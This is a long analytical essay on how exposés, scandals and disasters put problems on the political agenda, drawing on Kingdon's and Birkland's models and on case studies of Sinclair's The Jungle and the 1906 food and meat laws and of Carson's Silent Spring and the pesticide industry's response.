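# Exposés and Scandals as Triggers of Regulation, from The Jungle to Disclosures about AI

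## How exposés, scandals and disasters put a problem on the political agenda

An exposé is a published account revealing harm or wrongdoing that its authors say someone has hidden or ignored. It can be a newspaper series, a book, a documentary or a story built around leaked files. Journalists and reform-minded authors produce most exposés, often with help from a whistleblower, a current or former insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger. Popular history credits exposés with several well-known U.S. safety laws, beginning with the food and meat laws that followed Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* in 1906.

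Disasters have a stronger record than exposés of putting problems on the political agenda. The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act a year later. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives that case alongside the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which governments changed aviation security worldwide. An oil spill or a plane crash has a date, a place and visible damage, which make it hard for officials to ignore. The harm described in an exposé may be slow, scattered or still to come, and someone has to persuade readers that it is real. It is therefore far from obvious that a revelation can put a problem on the agenda when no disaster has happened. This matters in practice to people who want rules on artificial intelligence, since much of the harm they fear has not occurred.

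An exposé does not always become a scandal. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026), a study of corporate scandals and technology regulation, gives a scandal three features: somebody breaks a law or a norm, the breach becomes public, and the press covers it intensively amid public disapproval. An exposé can make the breach public, but intensive coverage and disapproval depend on the rest of the press and the public. If other newspapers ignore a careful, well-documented account, it stays an exposé, even when the breach is serious. Seriousness is a poor guide to which accounts become scandals. *Political Scandals as a Democratic Challenge* (Allern and von Sikorski, 2018), a review of research on political scandals, finds that serious breaches may go unreported while the press inflates trivial ones.

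### Kingdon's policy window

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, striking event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda, the set of problems that officials are seriously considering at a given time. The term comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in the United States for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He wanted to know why some issues rose to the top of their concerns and others never did.

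*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes Kingdon's model, which divides policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains ideas about what government should do, which specialists work on whether or not anyone in power has asked for them. The politics stream consists of the balance of parties in government, the wishes of interest groups and the national mood. The streams mostly run separately. A policy window opens when somebody can join a problem to an available solution while the politics favour it. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and they know that the window will soon close.

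On this account, solutions often come before the problems they are supposed to solve. Birkland's example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of September 11. The American right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004, long after the law took effect. A draft law or detailed proposal that predates the event can matter more to the outcome than anything the event reveals.

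Officials may learn of a problem when a statistic worsens, such as the crime rate or unemployment, or when an existing programme generates complaints. Kingdon thought these signs often need a push from a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. A disaster, he wrote, could "simply bowl over everything standing in the way". His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, an expensive imaging machine that came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. He thought symbols had less effect than disasters. They reinforced something already under way, and they caught on because they captured what people had vaguely sensed.

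An exposé fits that description of a symbol fairly well. If Kingdon was right, it should work best when the public already partly suspects the truth, and poorly when people are hearing about the danger for the first time.

He also held that a focusing event must be accompanied by an idea or worry already in circulation. A single event can be dismissed as a fluke. In his transport interviews, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after two aircraft collided over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crashed in Chicago the next year. The two crashes were so close together that they looked like a pattern.

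### Birkland's stricter test

Thomas Birkland found Kingdon's category too loose to study. Symbols and personal experiences do not happen at a definable time and place, and advocates constantly create new symbols, so researchers have no clear before and after to compare. In 1997 he kept only the events that overwhelm other issues on the agenda and wrote a definition that researchers could apply. Such an event is sudden and relatively uncommon, and a reasonable person could call it harmful or see in it a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular area or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

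Birkland calls any event that meets his definition a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will draw. With this label, researchers can gather all the events of a certain kind, including the many that do not affect the agenda, and count how many do.

DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, assessed whether Covid-19 fits the definition, and the same test is useful for scandals. The judgments about the pandemic below are theirs, while this report reached those about scandals by applying the criteria to typical corporate cases.

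| Criterion | Covid-19 | A typical corporate scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | No. Weeks passed between the first reports from Wuhan and wide coverage in the United States | Publication is sudden, but the conduct usually goes back years |
| Relatively uncommon | Yes | Misconduct is common; revelations that grip the public are rare |
| Harmful, or a sign of greater harm | Yes | Usually, though a broken norm is enough to cause a scandal |
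| Harm falls on one area or community | No. The pandemic was global | Varies, from one firm's patients to millions of scattered customers |
| Officials and public learn together | No. Officials knew first | Depends on whether a regulator already knew |

A scandal clearly meets only the harm criterion, and even that with a qualification. Whether it meets the last criterion, that officials and the public learn of the event at the same time, depends on who already knew. If only the company knew, officials and the public may well find out together, and the scandal qualifies. If a regulator had complaints on file for years, it does not, but the regulator's silence becomes part of the story and can make the scandal worse.

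Covid-19 failed most of Birkland's criteria but still dominated both Congress and the press. DeLeo and colleagues measured mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020 and found that Covid-19 had a far larger effect on both than SARS, Ebola or the influenza outbreaks. Congress had passed eleven laws on it by the third quarter of 2020. Many disasters that meet the criteria draw little response, so the criteria are best used to identify a set of comparable events, not to predict which will matter.

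### Whether scandals belong in the category

Culpepper and colleagues propose widening the definition of a focusing event to include corporate scandals, which they describe as a friendly amendment. They keep the requirements that the event be sudden and rare, but drop the requirements that its harm be concentrated and that everyone learn of it at the same time. In their view, an event becomes focusing by drawing public attention to a specific occurrence, bringing new people into a conflict that insiders had kept to themselves, and leaving elites unable to control how the press frames it. Their example is the financial crisis of 2008. Its harm was widespread, and Goldman Sachs knew the market was sinking well before the public did, but it would be strange to deny that the crisis focused attention on financial regulation.

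The argument about concentration is a good one. The argument about timing is weaker than it looks. Birkland's criterion compares the public with policymakers, so Goldman Sachs's private knowledge does not violate it. Still, the broader point holds, and a study of how attention moves has no good reason to exclude the Enron accounting fraud just because its victims lived in too many places. Culpepper and colleagues cite Enron among scandals that turned first the public and then lawmakers against a company.

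Widening the category to include scandals creates problems, most obviously with measurement. Birkland could rank disasters by deaths, property damage or the number of people in the area, and then test whether bigger events drew more attention. Scandals have no equivalent measure. The natural substitute is the volume of press coverage, but that is the attention the researcher is trying to explain.

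A related problem is circularity. Culpepper and colleagues define focusing events partly by their effect, as things that propel an issue onto the agenda, and scandals partly by intense coverage. These definitions leave out failures, so anyone who studies famous scandals to find out what exposés achieve will miss the exposés that nobody read and overrate the method. It would be better to count exposés, as Birkland counts potential focusing events, and ask how many became scandals and how many of those had any political effect. Nobody appears to have a full count of this kind, and the cases that people remember are mostly successes.

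Birkland observes that the term "focusing event" usually excludes anything that major players can plan in advance for strategic advantage, such as a protest rally. Unlike an earthquake, an exposé is always planned. A reporter or editor chooses the day, and a whistleblower may talk to legislators before talking to the press. This lets them publish when a bill is ready and needs support, but it also makes it easy for the accused to dismiss the whole affair as a campaign.

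### What the press contributes

Disasters with vivid pictures and sympathetic victims meet the ordinary standards of news, so they are almost guaranteed coverage, while scandals must compete for it. The fullest evidence on this concerns American presidents. In *Scandal Potential*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan calls a political scandal a "co-production" of the press and the opposition party, and argues that the evidence of wrongdoing is usually so ambiguous that circumstances determine whether a scandal breaks out.

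Whether a controversy becomes a scandal depends partly on how crowded the news already is. In the *Washington Post* for 1977 to 2008, Nyhan found 28 occasions when a front-page story first called a controversy around the president or the executive branch a scandal. He measured crowding by the length of the opening segments of the television networks' evening news, which grow when something big has happened. Because a large scandal itself fills the news, he looked at the crowding caused by severe hurricanes, plane crashes, mass shootings and celebrity deaths, which had nothing to do with the president's conduct. This crowding made new scandals less likely. For a quiet week in March 1992, when the *Post* first treated the government's handling of loans to Iraq as a scandal, his model put the chance of a scandal at 0.105. When he simulated a news shock that week as large as the death of Princess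 Diana, the chance fell to 0.036.

The estimate deserves some caution. No new scandal began in any week with one of these outside events, but scandals began in only about one week in sixty overall, so the result could be partly luck. Nyhan finds the same effect on the number of front-page scandal stories in a week, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The data cover presidents but no companies, and they come from one newspaper in a period that ended before social media had reshaped the news. Nyhan also cites research showing that other events crowd foreign disasters out of American news. The difference between disasters and scandals is one of degree, but it puts exposé writers at a disadvantage, because a domestic disaster is among the events most likely to push a scandal off the front page.

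Scholars disagree about how much the press matters in putting a problem on the agenda. Kingdon's interviewees gave it a small role, and he agreed with them. In 1993, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave it a larger one, describing a loop in which coverage and official attention reinforce each other. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) treats the media chiefly as an amplifier that helps officials decide which of many signals to take seriously. It also reports Wolfe's finding that coverage affected how fast a bill moved through Congress but had no direct effect on whether it passed.

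### Why company scandals cross party lines

A president's opponents have strong reason to publicize a scandal, while his supporters have strong reason to doubt it. Nyhan found that scandals are much more likely when the opposition's voters already dislike the president. When the leak of the CIA officer Valerie Plame's name became a scandal in 2003, 16 per cent of Democrats approved of George W. Bush, and Nyhan's model put the chance of a scandal that week at 52 per cent. If their approval had been at its peak after September 11, the estimate would have been 11 per cent. Partisans also react more strongly to wrongdoing by the other side, and left-leaning newspapers are more likely to cover scandals on the right, and vice versa.

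Companies normally have no party affiliation, so Culpepper and colleagues argue that corporate scandals are closer to what political scientists call valence events, in which all parties condemn the wrongdoing and compete to look best at dealing with it. Most voters have also never formed a firm view on data protection or bank capital, and the parties have not told them which view to hold, so new information can still change their minds. In their survey experiment, readers on the left and right in four countries became more supportive of regulation to a similar degree. They allow an exception for companies whose chief executive is a political figure, which is becoming more common in technology, where several heads of large firms now play prominent parts in politics.

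A corporate exposé is probably harder to turn into a scandal than a political one, because there may be no opposition party to pursue the company. An opposition party supplies quotations, hearings and a reason to keep the story alive, and reporters rely on it to shield them from criticism. Nyhan notes that a potential scandal over the Bush administration's ties to Enron faded partly because the opposition did not sustain it. Without an opposition party, journalists have to guess what will shock the public. Once a corporate exposé has become a scandal, however, it is probably easier to turn into a law than a political one.

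### How attention fades

Even a successful scandal holds public attention for only a limited time. The economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle in 1972. As DeLeo and colleagues summarise it, an event causes a sudden rise in concern, which Downs called "alarmed discovery", and interest then declines as people realise what the solutions would cost.

Birkland describes reformers hurrying to attach their proposals to an event while the public is still alarmed, and opponents stalling until discussion turns to costs. In his research he looked for effects over the two years after an event, though he allows that some fade much faster and others last much longer. He is less pessimistic than Downs, since an event can lead to a law or an agency that remains after the public loses interest.

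Reformers probably have less time to act after an exposé than after a disaster. When a ship runs aground, the event is obvious and only its cause needs investigating. A company accused in an exposé can deny the facts themselves, and reformers may then have to wait for a commission, court or regulator to confirm them while interest fades. But a reporter with a large store of documents can publish in instalments. DeLeo and colleagues found that a lingering crisis such as Covid-19 can open several policy windows in succession, and a staged release may do something similar on a smaller scale.

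### What can come of it

Getting a problem on the agenda does not guarantee action, and the possible results differ in whom they bind and for how long. A statute binds a whole industry until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. An agency rule can apply as widely, but the agency writes it under powers it already has, and a later administration can start to undo it. A regulator or prosecutor can also act against a named firm under existing law, which gives the firm's competitors no new duties. A court settlement binds those who sign it, sometimes on terms that no legislature would have passed. A company can also change its conduct without being ordered to, and later change it back. Often the only result is debate or a resignation.

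Culpepper and colleagues argue that scandals are powerful because they offer a simple moral story with a clear villain, which makes people angry and more willing to support regulation. But the more obvious ending to such a story is that the villain pays a fine or goes to prison and the rules stay the same.

A new law is weak evidence that anyone learned from the event that prompted it. After the school shooting at Columbine in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress eventually responded to school violence mainly with harsher penalties and money for school security, which it could easily legislate.

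People also sometimes credit a disaster with a change that began before it. Baumgartner and Jones found that the closed circle of officials who had promoted nuclear power in the United States had already collapsed by 1974, along with the industry's prospects. That was five years before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people believe killed the industry.

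## The Jungle and the food and meat laws of 1906

On June 30, 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt signed two laws that gave the U.S. government broad new powers over food. The Pure Food and Drugs Act barred adulterated and mislabelled food and medicine from trade between the states. The Meat Inspection Act extended federal inspection beyond the killing floor to the rest of the packinghouses that sold across state lines. Textbooks usually credit both laws to *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meatpacking district, which was published that February. According to *Roosevelt the Reformer*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, reform would have died in Congress without the novel. There is a strong case that the novel led to the meat law, but a much weaker one for the food law, which the Senate passed in the same month that the novel came out.

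### Food law before the novel

Members of Congress introduced 190 measures to protect buyers of food and drugs between January 1879 and June 1906. Eight became law and 141 got no further than their introduction, according to Regier's *The Struggle for Federal Food and Drugs Legislation*. The two chambers seemed to have an understanding that whenever one passed a food bill, the other would block it. By 1906 nearly every state had a pure food law, but a state could do little about goods that arrived from elsewhere in their original packaging.

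Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, attribute the deadlock largely to quarrels between industries that each wanted a law to hurt its rivals. Cottonseed-oil producers defeated a bill in 1892 because hog farmers hoped to use it against lard mixed with cottonseed oil. Makers of two kinds of baking powder fought over the wording of later bills. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted labels that would expose cheaper blends, and the blenders organised to stop them. The makers of patent medicines, branded remedies that often contained undisclosed alcohol or opiates, opposed any bill that covered their products. They also had influence over the press, because many of their advertising contracts with newspapers lapsed if the state banned the remedies.

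Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture from 1883, was the most persistent advocate of a federal law. Over sixteen years he and his staff published a long bulletin on food adulteration, product by product. In 1902 he began feeding common preservatives to young men from the department. Newspapers followed the men and called them his "poison squad".

The federal government already inspected meat before *The Jungle*. Several European countries had banned American pork for fear of trichinosis, and in 1890 and 1891 Congress authorised the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Animal Industry to inspect livestock before and after slaughter. The large packers quickly took up the service, which helped them sell abroad. By 1900 it covered 149 packinghouses in 46 cities, according to *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle* (Wade, 1991). But the inspectors had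 authority only over the animals and their carcasses, and no government official checked what went into sausages or cans.

Chicago meat also had a bad reputation from the Spanish-American War of 1898. General Nelson Miles blamed it for sickness among his troops and said the chilled beef was what "you might call embalmed". A government commission and a military court both rejected the charge. Contaminated water had done most of the harm, though careless handling of the beef had contributed. The accusation persisted, and Sinclair repeated it in his novel as fact. Many readers in 1906 therefore already suspected the packers, and Kingdon would have expected a symbol to catch on under those conditions.

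Magazines had also campaigned for the food bill. In October 1905, Samuel Hopkins Adams began a series in *Collier's* that compared the claims made for patent medicines with chemical analyses of their contents. One of them, Peruna, was 28 per cent alcohol. Women's groups and other consumers petitioned Congress, and doctors lobbied for the bill. Roosevelt asked for a law in his message of December 5, 1905, and the Senate passed one by 63 votes to 4 on February 21, 1906. The bill then sat in the House for four months.

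### How Sinclair wrote the book

Sinclair was a struggling novelist who had recently become a socialist. The editor of *Appeal to Reason*, a socialist newspaper, gave him a $500 advance for a serial about what socialists called wage slavery. He arrived in Chicago in October 1904, soon after the packinghouse workers had lost a strike, and announced that he would write the *Uncle Tom's Cabin* of the labour movement.

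Upton Sinclair spent seven weeks in Chicago researching *The Jungle*. In his autobiography he claimed to have passed through the plants "again and again", but in 1906 he told an interviewer that he had gone inside three times, once on an ordinary guided tour. He got the rest of his material from workers and local residents, from a socialist pamphlet by Algie Simons, and from Adolphe Smith, a correspondent for the British medical journal the *Lancet*, who published his own criticisms of the packinghouses in January 1905.

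The novel follows Jurgis Rudkus, a Lithuanian immigrant, as the packinghouses and the city destroy his family. In short passages about meat, Sinclair described condemned carcasses being put back among the good ones, poisoned rats going into the sausage hoppers, and workers falling into the rendering vats and being made into lard. Five publishers refused the book before Doubleday accepted a version that Sinclair had cut by almost a third. Doubleday's publicist gave newspapers excerpts and sent the president an advance copy.

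### The official inquiries

The accusation that federal inspectors were passing bad meat troubled Roosevelt most. He asked the Department of Agriculture to investigate, and in early March a committee visited 21 Chicago plants, 18 with federal inspection and three without. It found good, fair and bad conditions, often in the same building and sometimes in the same room. The three uninspected plants were generally dirty throughout.

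Roosevelt complained that this gave him no clear answer and sent the same men back to the specific charges. They replied that Sinclair had "selected the worst possible condition" he could find and ignored the good plants. They called his story about the rats a "deliberate misrepresentation of fact". Roosevelt published neither report until the House Agriculture Committee forced him to. He had feared a whitewash, and the department's verdict on Sinclair should be treated with caution because it was in effect judging its own inspectors. But its investigators listed so many filthy rooms that a deliberate whitewash seems unlikely.

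Roosevelt had meanwhile sent two outsiders, Charles Neill, the federal Commissioner of Labor, and James Bronson Reynolds, a social reformer. They spent two and a half weeks in Chicago and turned away most of the affidavits people offered because they could not check them. In *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, Reynolds and Neill (1906) promised to state as fact only what they had verified in person.

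The investigators saw workers shovel meat scraps off wet wooden floors on which other workers spat. In a room with no water, a man making sausage for export knelt on the meat in his dirty apron. A freshly cleaned hog fell from its rail, slid partway into a privy, and was sent to the cooling room unwashed. In one plant, pieces of pigskin and bits of rope lay among the scraps meant for "potted ham". Two other plants were stripping the labels from old cans, heating the contents and putting on new labels. One plant's cans were more than two years old.

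All such cans carried a label with a statement that the contents had passed inspection under the 1891 act, followed by the words "Quality guaranteed". The inspectors had seen the animal at slaughter and nothing after that. This was probably the most useful finding for legislators, because it showed a gap in the law that Congress could close.

Reynolds and Neill also praised the inspection after slaughter as careful and conscientious, and they found that carcasses stayed fairly clean as far as the cooling room. They told the House committee that their criticisms applied only to canned and preserved meat.

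Some of the worst charges remained unproven. Neill and Reynolds could not yet say whether packers used dyes and chemicals to disguise spoiled meat, and they did not mention rats. Reynolds told the committee that they had tried and failed to verify some of Sinclair's statements. They broke their own rule at least once, by passing on the opinion of unnamed physicians that tuberculosis was unusually common among the workers.

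### From the threat to the signature

Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana read the novel in March and began drafting a meat bill. He wrote about twenty versions and sent every third or fourth to the Secretary of Agriculture for comment. Versions of the food bill had circulated for decades, but the meat bill did not exist until the exposé appeared, though it extended an inspection service that had been running for fifteen years.

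Roosevelt had his own quarrel with the packers. In March a judge had ruled in their favour when Roosevelt's government tried to prosecute company officials for violating an injunction against collusion. Even so, in his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Charles Patrick Neill* (1906) of May 23, he warned against acting hastily on meat. Two days later Beveridge offered his bill as an amendment to the Department of Agriculture's annual spending bill, and the Senate adopted it without debate.

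The packers were desperate to keep the Neill-Reynolds findings out of the newspapers, so Roosevelt could threaten to publish them. The packers prompted more than a thousand telegrams urging him not to. In the House, the amendment went to the Committee on Agriculture, whose chairman, James Wadsworth, was friendly to the packers. Efforts to weaken it began there. On June 4 Roosevelt sent the report to Congress, and the press printed it at once.

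In his covering message, he also threatened to order the packers to stop putting inspection labels on canned goods if Congress did not extend inspection to every stage of preparation. He called the report preliminary and said the investigation was continuing. Reynolds and Neill had noted that a fuller version would list defects in particular houses, so packers who kept fighting the bill had reason to fear that their own plants would appear in it.

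The packers answered that their plants were clean and their products wholesome, and The Houston Post (1906) ran the denial on its front page beside Roosevelt's charges. Customers were not convinced, and Thomas Wilson, a Chicago packer, testified that sales of meat and meat products had fallen by more than half. Another packer said that the agitation had spread to every country in Europe and was damaging American trade. The companies concluded that only government inspection could restore confidence, so they went from opposing it to supporting it.

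Roosevelt kept pressing Wadsworth over the details. In a June 14 letter printed in The Leavenworth Times (1906), he wrote that the committee's substitute looked worse the more closely he examined it. The committee restored most of what it had taken out, and the House passed the bill by a large majority.

The fall in sales probably did more to move the meatpackers than the prospect of new rules. A scandal about a company's product can drive away customers before any legislator acts. The packers accepted a law because they needed the government to vouch for them. An exposé that doesn't make customers less eager to buy will not have the same effect.

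### What the packers won

The Meat Inspection Act required federal inspectors to examine carcasses after slaughter and to follow the meat through processing and canning. It authorized the Secretary of Agriculture to set sanitary standards for the plants, and it prohibited false labels and the interstate sale of uninspected meat. Farmers who slaughtered their own animals were largely exempt. These provisions covered most of what Reynolds and Neill had recommended.

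The packers won the disputes over who would pay for inspection and whether canned meat had to carry a date. Beveridge and Roosevelt wanted the packers to pay a fee for each animal, which Roosevelt said would never exceed eight cents. He worried that if inspection depended on money from Congress, legislators could cut its funding once the public lost interest. The House instead gave the inspection service a permanent $3 million a year from the Treasury. Senators offered to split the cost between the packers and the Treasury, with packers paying five cents for each head of cattle and three for each smaller animal, but the House refused by 193 votes to 45. With the whole agricultural budget at stake, the Senate gave way on June 29. Senator Porter McCumber of North Dakota, a leading supporter of both laws, conceded defeat with "We have met the enemy and we are theirs," adapting a famous naval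 dispatch.

The permanent appropriation partly addressed Roosevelt's worry, since Congress did not have to renew it. But in 1934 Congress replaced it with annual appropriations (Justia, *2018 US Code*, 2018).

The other concession let packers leave the date off their cans. Reynolds and Neill had asked for dated labels after watching workers prepare two-year-old stock to look new. Several senators objected to losing the provision but thought it too minor to risk the whole bill over.

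### What the workers got

Sinclair had wanted to change the lives of the plants' workers, but neither law dealt with how they were treated. Reynolds and Neill had devoted a whole part of their official report to the treatment of employees. They described women working in wet rooms at 38°F, girls of sixteen standing for ten hours a day at jobs they could have done sitting down, and men eating lunch on the kerb because no plant gave its male labourers a place to eat. Yet all their proposals for legislation concerned the meat. They treated the workers' health largely as a danger to consumers, who might catch diseases from them. Workers may have gained cleaner rooms as a by-product of the sanitary rules.

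Sinclair later wrote that he had aimed "at the public's heart, and by accident I hit it in the stomach". It was not entirely an accident. Wade found that in September 1905, while trying to sell the manuscript to Macmillan, Sinclair had promised that its "spoiled meat sensations" would make it a success. He seems to have hoped that readers drawn by the passages on meat would also be persuaded by the book's socialism.

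The outcome probably had less to do with Sinclair's intentions than with who felt threatened. Millions of voters ate sausage, but few had any connection with a packinghouse. Revelations about the meat gave them a selfish reason to want a law, and the government already ran part of the obvious remedy, federal meat inspection. Federal control over wages and hours in private factories would have been a far more radical step, and Congress had no bill for it under consideration that summer.

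### How much the book explains

Wade argues that Sinclair's contemporaries and later historians contradict *The Jungle* on many points. The novel puts fifty or sixty people in a flat, but Caroline Hedger, a local doctor who was also a severe critic of the packers, counted about four families to a building of four flats. Sinclair's immigrants have no church or clubs and get no help from their union, though the district had eight ethnic Catholic churches and the union had won higher wages and steadier hours. Roosevelt told a journalist that three-quarters of what Sinclair said was false.

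She is persuasive about the workers' lives and the rats, but she goes too far on the handling of meat. She relies heavily on the Department of Agriculture's committee and on a study of canned meat that Wiley published in 1902, and chemical tests on samples could not show whether someone had picked the meat up off the floor. She also credits Reynolds and Neill with seeing clean brick and cement floors in the packinghouses. They wrote only that some floors were of brick or cement, and the one spotless slaughterhouse they described was in New York. Reynolds and Neill could not confirm much of what Sinclair had told them, but what they saw for themselves was bad enough to justify a law, and Roosevelt sent Congress their report rather than the novel.

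Other critics accept that the law followed the book but deny that it was a defeat for the packers. The historian Gabriel Kolko first made this case at length in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), arguing that the large companies were keen supporters of inspection. They wanted to bring small packers under control and strengthen their own export trade, according to a passage reprinted by Econlib (2010). Sinclair came to agree in part, writing that federal inspection had begun at the packers' request and that the public paid for it for the packers' benefit. By 1904 federal inspectors already covered 73 per cent of the American beef kill, according to *The Progressive Era*, a Mises Institute history hostile to regulation, so the burden of compulsory inspection would fall mainly on smaller rivals.

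In May and June the packers fought Beveridge's amendment until their sales collapsed, which does not fit the view that they wanted this law all along. Newman (2024) gives an account in *Playing the Defense* that fits these events better. He argues that the Chicago packers were lobbying defensively against proposals from cattlemen, local butchers and other rivals, and turned a threatening bill into one that favoured them. Large firms received the largest inspection subsidies, and the cost of compliance drove smaller ones out of business.

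The rule that helped the large packers could also help the people who ate the meat, because it burdened the plants without federal inspection, which were the dirtiest that the department's committee visited. Kolko and Newman explain the terms of the law, particularly who paid, more convincingly than they explain why Congress passed it that June.

Law and Libecap tried to measure the effect of the press on the Food and Drugs Act. They found only two usable roll calls, both in the Senate: a vote on March 3, 1903, on whether to take up an earlier food and drug bill, and the vote of February 21, 1906. For each, they ran a probit regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a senator or his state changed the probability that he voted yes. The characteristics included party, ideology, the value of patent medicines made in the state, the number of doctors, the presence of straight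 or blended whiskey producers, and residents' dues to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which stood in for the strength of reform groups.

In 1903, an extra dollar of patent-medicine output per resident lowered the chance that a senator would vote yes by about 14 percentage points, and senators from whiskey-blending states were strongly opposed. Temperance dues had no clear effect. By 1906, after the *Collier's* articles, the influence of patent-medicine makers and blenders was no longer distinguishable from zero, and temperance dues had become a strong predictor of support. Law and Libecap conclude that the muckrakers ended the deadlock by rousing consumers and making it politically harder for senators to side with the industries.

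The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence is thin. Only four senators voted against the bill in 1906. The average that Law and Libecap report for that vote, 0.71, matches 63 yes votes out of 89 senators, so they appear to have counted the 22 who did not vote as opponents. If so, the 1906 result mostly compares supporters with absentees. Chance could also explain some of the change between the two votes. A rough calculation from Law and Libecap's standard errors suggests that it could account for the shifts in the patent-medicine and temperance variables, but probably not for the shift among the blenders. With only two votes to compare, anything else that changed in those three years could be responsible, including Wiley's experiments, the pure food committee that the national federation of women's clubs set up in 1904, and Roosevelt's request for a law. Dyck, Moss and Zingales later studied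 muckraking magazines and votes in Congress more widely.

Even if the result is right, it concerns Adams and *Collier's* rather than *The Jungle*. Law and Libecap attribute the Republican swing towards the bill to Roosevelt's efforts after the novel came out, but the Senate voted the month it was published, and Roosevelt had asked for the law the previous December. The food bill was still waiting in the House when the meat scandal broke, so the novel could have affected it only there. James Mann of Illinois, one of the bill's managers in the House, blamed the delay on spending bills and said that the leaders had always promised to take it up. They did so on June 21, with the public in uproar over meat, and the House passed its version by 241 votes to 17. The scandal may have made the leaders keep their promise, but nobody can say whether they would have kept it anyway, and the credit that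 textbooks give the novel for the food law depends on that.

The Food and Drugs Act did little about the remedies that Adams had exposed. Government lawyers had trouble winning cases, and a 1912 amendment required them to prove that a manufacturer meant to defraud when making false claims for a cure. Law and Libecap conclude that the government never successfully regulated the patent-medicine trade under the 1906 law.

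## Silent Spring and the road to the 1972 DDT ban

Congress passed the meat law less than five months after *The Jungle* came out. *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, appeared in September 1962, but the U.S. government took almost ten years to end most use of DDT, the insecticide she had made notorious. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gave the order on June 14, 1972. Sinclair had written about filth that an inspector could see in a packinghouse. Much of what Carson feared had not happened yet, and she could not say how many people it would hurt, if any.

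### What Carson claimed

Chemists first made DDT in 1874, but nobody knew it killed insects until 1939. The United States produced it in bulk during the Second World War to fight typhus and malaria abroad. Farmers, foresters and householders adopted it after the war because it was cheap, killed many kinds of insect and kept working long after spraying. Americans used about 1.35 billion pounds in thirty years, according to the EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975).

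Carson, a marine biologist who had left the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service to write, had already published three best-sellers about the sea. In *Silent Spring*, Carson (1962) argued that the qualities that made DDT popular also made it dangerous. It lasted for years in soil and water, and it dissolved in fat, so animals stored it and each predator took in what its prey had stored. Spraying also left the most resistant insects alive to breed. She concluded that massive chemical control had achieved little and could leave people with worse pests than before.

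One of Carson's clearest examples was Clear Lake in California, where officials treated the water with DDD, a close relative of DDT, at no more than one part in fifty million. Grebes, a fish-eating water bird, began to die. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, their fat contained 1,600 parts per million of DDD. That is about 80,000 times the concentration in the water.

The following year, a panel of nine scientists reviewed the evidence for the White House. Their report, the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Use of Pesticides* (1963), summarized the harms that researchers had documented by then. In some heavily sprayed areas, nearly 80 per cent of the birds had died. Robins in Wisconsin and Michigan had died in large numbers after eating earthworms full of DDT from fallen elm leaves. In 1954 and again in 1956, spraying against a forest pest had nearly wiped out that year's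 young salmon in the Miramichi River in New Brunswick. Misuse of pesticides killed about 150 Americans a year, about half of them children. Americans with no special exposure carried an average of 12 parts per million of DDT and its breakdown products in their fat.

The claim that those small amounts would cause illness was a prediction. Carson gave a chapter to cancer and reported the view of Wilhelm Hueper, of the National Cancer Institute, that DDT was a carcinogen. The panel was more cautious and thought the studies so far were too limited to predict what DDT would do to people over a lifetime. Volunteers who swallowed up to 35 milligrams a day had shown no apparent ill effects over 18 months, though their fat held more than twenty times the usual amount of DDT. Rats fed DDT had liver changes but no tumours. Mice fed dieldrin, a related insecticide, had four times the normal rate of liver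 tumours.

Carson opened *Silent Spring* with an imaginary American town where no birds sang, as a forecast of what could happen. She told readers that no single place had suffered everything she described.

A reporter who exposes a single harm can usually name the plant, product and person to blame, but Carson was describing a whole class of chemicals that farmers, foresters and town councils sprayed lawfully, often on official advice. The panel noted that some wildlife deaths followed programmes that officials had carried out exactly as planned. Hardly anybody had broken a law or a norm, so her account lacked the usual elements of a scandal. Her readers also could not protect themselves by buying less of a product, as Sinclair's had done with meat, because the residue was already in their bodies.

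### The industry's reply

*The New Yorker* printed about a third of the text in June 1962, and the chemical companies attacked it before the book went on sale. Velsicol, which made the insecticide chlordane, sent the publisher, Houghton Mifflin, a five-page lawyer's letter listing Carson's supposed errors and threatening to sue. The letter survives among her papers at Yale. According to *Velsicol Chemical vs. Rachel Carson* (2010), a blog post about the find, the company also portrayed her as a tool of Communism. Houghton Mifflin published the book anyway, and Velsicol never sued.

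The National Agricultural Chemicals Association, the pesticide makers' trade body, paid for advertisements, pamphlets and a newspaper insert. The Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* puts the cost at $25,000, while *'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer*, an encyclopedia article, puts it at over $250,000. The smaller figure may be an opening budget, or one of the sources may have misplaced a zero. The association was still campaigning in the autumn of 1968, when it sent more than 3,500 editors a cartoon that credited a pesticide with saving Great Lakes trout from lampreys, according to its own bulletin (National Agricultural Chemicals Association, 1968).

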